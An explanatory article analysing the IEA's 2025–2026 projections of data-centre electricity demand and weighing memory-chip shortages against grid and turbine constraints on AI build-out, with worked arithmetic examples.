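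Software can ease the memory shortage faster than new factories can. The IEA cites research which found that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance halves roughly every eight months. Over the two years it takes to bring a chip factory into operation, that makes three halvings:

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

A company content with the same performance could therefore use an eighth of the computing. But companies tend to use such savings to run larger models and longer tasks, so the IEA still expects electricity use to rise in the near term.

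### The IEA's projections

In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. That requires average growth of 14% a year:

(950 ÷ 485)^(1/5) = 1.144

Data centre electricity consumption grew 17% in 2025. At that rate it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, so the Base Case already assumes a modest slowdown in percentage growth. The annual increase still gets larger, from 70 TWh in 2025 to an average of 93 TWh a year to 2030.

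Consumption by AI-focused data centres more than triples between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh, so they add at least 310 TWh, or two-thirds of the total growth. Their consumption grows faster than annual accelerator shipments, which increase by a factor of 2.2. This is partly because each year's new servers add to those already running.

The Base Case is one of four that the agency developed in 2025 and kept in 2026.

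| Case | What it assumes | Change since the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Base | current trends in AI, investment and supply shortages | almost none |
| Lift-Off | stronger AI adoption, with shortages easing over time | closer to the Base Case in the near term |
| Headwinds | slower adoption, weaker investment, local and electricity supply delays | separates from the Base Case somewhat later |
| High Efficiency | the same demand for AI as the Base Case, met with less energy | separates from the Base Case somewhat later |

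The Base Case figure for 2030 rose only from 945 to 950 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in* describes the lower near-term path of the Lift-Off Case as the only significant revision. That lower path is also the clearest sign of how seriously the agency takes the shortages, because stronger demand cannot raise consumption much when supply sets the limit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose companies want to install 22 GW of AI servers a year in the Base Case and 35 GW in the Lift-Off Case. With unlimited supply, the two cases differ by 13 GW. If memory shortages cap installations at 25 GW a year, the difference shrinks to 3 GW. A shortage of connected sites would have the same effect, so the revision does not show which shortage the agency considers worse.

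The IEA kept its Base Case because it judged that financial and physical obstacles roughly offset booming investment and longer project lists. It is less certain about the years after 2030. New factories and power lines should ease the shortages by then, and the agency thinks consumption could exceed its current projection.

### A model that starts from servers

The IEA's demand model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, since servers use most of a data centre's electricity. The agency takes shipments for the next five years from IT industry forecasts, including those of the research company Omdia. It then estimates how much power the servers draw and how much goes to cooling and other equipment.

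This makes sense for a world total, because each server exists only once, whereas connection queues include duplicate and speculative projects.

Forecasting server shipments is much less informative about the grid. It can show that manufacturers will probably make enough servers to use 950 TWh, but not whether northern Virginia or Dallas can power them. The agency does account for energy shortages in its cases. Still, a shipment forecast cannot separate the effects of chip supply and power supply, because a company that expects to wait for electricity may order fewer servers, and the grid shortage would then appear in the model as low shipments.

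A serious grid problem might also barely change the world total. Suppose manufacturers ship 20 GW of AI servers a year, roughly the Base Case figure for 2030, and each gigawatt leads to an average draw of 0.8 GW, cooling included. The second figure is assumed. One year's servers would use:

20 × 0.8 × 8.76 = 140 TWh a year

If a quarter of each year's new servers spent a year in storage waiting for power, 5 GW would always be idle and consumption would be 35 TWh lower, which is less than 4% of 950 TWh. Consumption can therefore be in line with the projection, as it was in 2025, even if many developers wait a long time for grid power.

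The agency notes that the 25 GW memory ceiling is broadly in line with additions in the Base Case, but this is weaker evidence of a memory constraint than it seems. The Base Case starts from industry forecasts, which probably already allow for scarce memory, so the two figures are not independent. They also cover different years, since the ceiling applies through 2027 and the Base Case figure of 20 GW is for 2030. And if the world adds only 20 GW when memory would allow 25 GW, memory is not strictly the limit. The tenfold price rise and the fall in stocks to about three weeks' supply are better evidence that manufacturers wanted more memory than they could get.

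### Can money solve the power shortage?

Commentators on the IEA's work put different weight on power. *The IEA Weighs in* stresses that energy "isn't the only story in the AI sector", since it accounts for 20% of projected data centre investment. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), describes computing as an infrastructure problem, because expanding grids and approving power plants take far longer than building data centres.

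The figures for the hypothetical 100 MW site support the view that power is a cost companies can pay. At the latest PJM auction price, its share of capacity charges would be roughly:

100 MW × $325 × 365 = $11.9 million a year

That is 0.4% of the $3 billion assumed earlier for building and equipping the site. Onsite gas power would cost $70–100 million a year more than the cheapest grid power. But assuming $2 billion of the budget went on servers that last five years, they would lose $400 million in value each year they stood idle. The developer would do better to pay for the gas plant, provided it could get one quickly. The Tennessee data centre that started on gas turbines shows that this can work.

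A high bid may only move one developer ahead of another. When PJM reran its auction without the price cap, the price rose by 71% and the auction secured just 77 MW more. Although the rerun used the original offers, it suggests that higher prices bring very little extra generation at short notice.

Turbines pose the same problem. The Base Case adds 93 TWh a year, an average draw of about 10.6 GW. If data centres draw 70% of their peak on average, that means 15 GW of new peak demand each year. The IEA estimates that onsite plants need 30–70% more capacity than the demand they serve, so if every new data centre in the world generated its own power from gas, developers would need:

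15 × 1.3 = 20 GW of turbines a year

15 × 1.7 = 26 GW of turbines a year

The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, so data centres would take between a third and about half of their output, leaving much less for the utilities that supply everyone else. Rich companies could perhaps outbid those utilities for future production, but customers have already reserved many of the slots for the next few years. Most data centre operators prefer the grid anyway, according to the IEA, and using power flexibly could get some of them connected sooner.

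In its study of share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, the agency found that AI has not raised the value of energy companies in general, because its energy demand is too small compared with the whole sector. But the share prices of makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups, have become more closely tied to AI. Investors seem to expect AI to benefit suppliers of scarce equipment more than energy producers as a whole. That fits the view that the world has enough energy for AI but cannot deliver it quickly to the right places.

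People who see power as the main limit can point out that many projects wait five to ten years for a connection, and that some data centre operators have secured chips before they have the power to run them. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, also emphasised electricity in the agency's April press release, saying that countries offering rapid access to it will be ahead.

However, some of the apparent power shortage comes from inflated forecasts. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts cut 91% from their estimate of the extra capacity PJM might need to buy. Plentiful electricity also does not guarantee growth. China has plenty, but a shortage of advanced chips holds back its data centres. China is an unusual case because US export controls restrict its access to the best foreign chips.

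For now, memory probably limits the world's output of AI servers more than electricity does, while electricity is probably the tighter limit on new sites in crowded regions. Showing that electricity already limits AI worldwide would require evidence that large numbers of accelerators are idle for lack of power. Some operators reportedly have chips waiting for power, but the reports don't show how common this is. The balance could change before 2030 if memory makers expand faster than grids do.

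### What changed in late 2026

The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, did not change the projection much. According to Euronews, its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed, puts data centre consumption at roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030. That is about 5% above the 950 TWh projected in April, and rounding may explain part of the difference. Average growth from 2025 would be about 16% a year instead of 14%, still slightly below the 2025 rate.

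The agency also extended its satellite tracking to 93 very large AI data centres. *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that together they could draw 50 GW. That is about the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to 金融界, which adds that data centre capacity had grown tenfold in two years. In April the agency had found that the capacity of AI factories had more than tripled in 18 months, a pace equal to a little over fourfold growth in two years. The two findings may cover different groups of sites, so they do not prove that construction sped up, but shortages had not stopped the largest projects.

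If developers completed all 93 and the sites drew 70% of their peak on average, they would use:

50 × 0.7 × 8.76 = 307 TWh a year

This equals two-thirds of the growth that the Base Case projects to 2030, although some of the capacity was already running in 2025. With so much demand at so few sites, a few late grid connections could affect the world total. Companies could install the servers elsewhere, but few other places could supply several gigawatts at short notice.

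The Outlook warns that data centres are pushing grids towards their limits. In some of the main growth markets, building every planned project would require more power than the current local peak. 金融界's account does not mention memory or report a ranking of the shortages. An energy report would naturally emphasise grids, so this emphasis is not good evidence that the agency now considers electricity the main constraint. Forecasts from IDC and the memory makers since April suggest that memory will limit server production beyond late 2027, the agency's minimum estimate.
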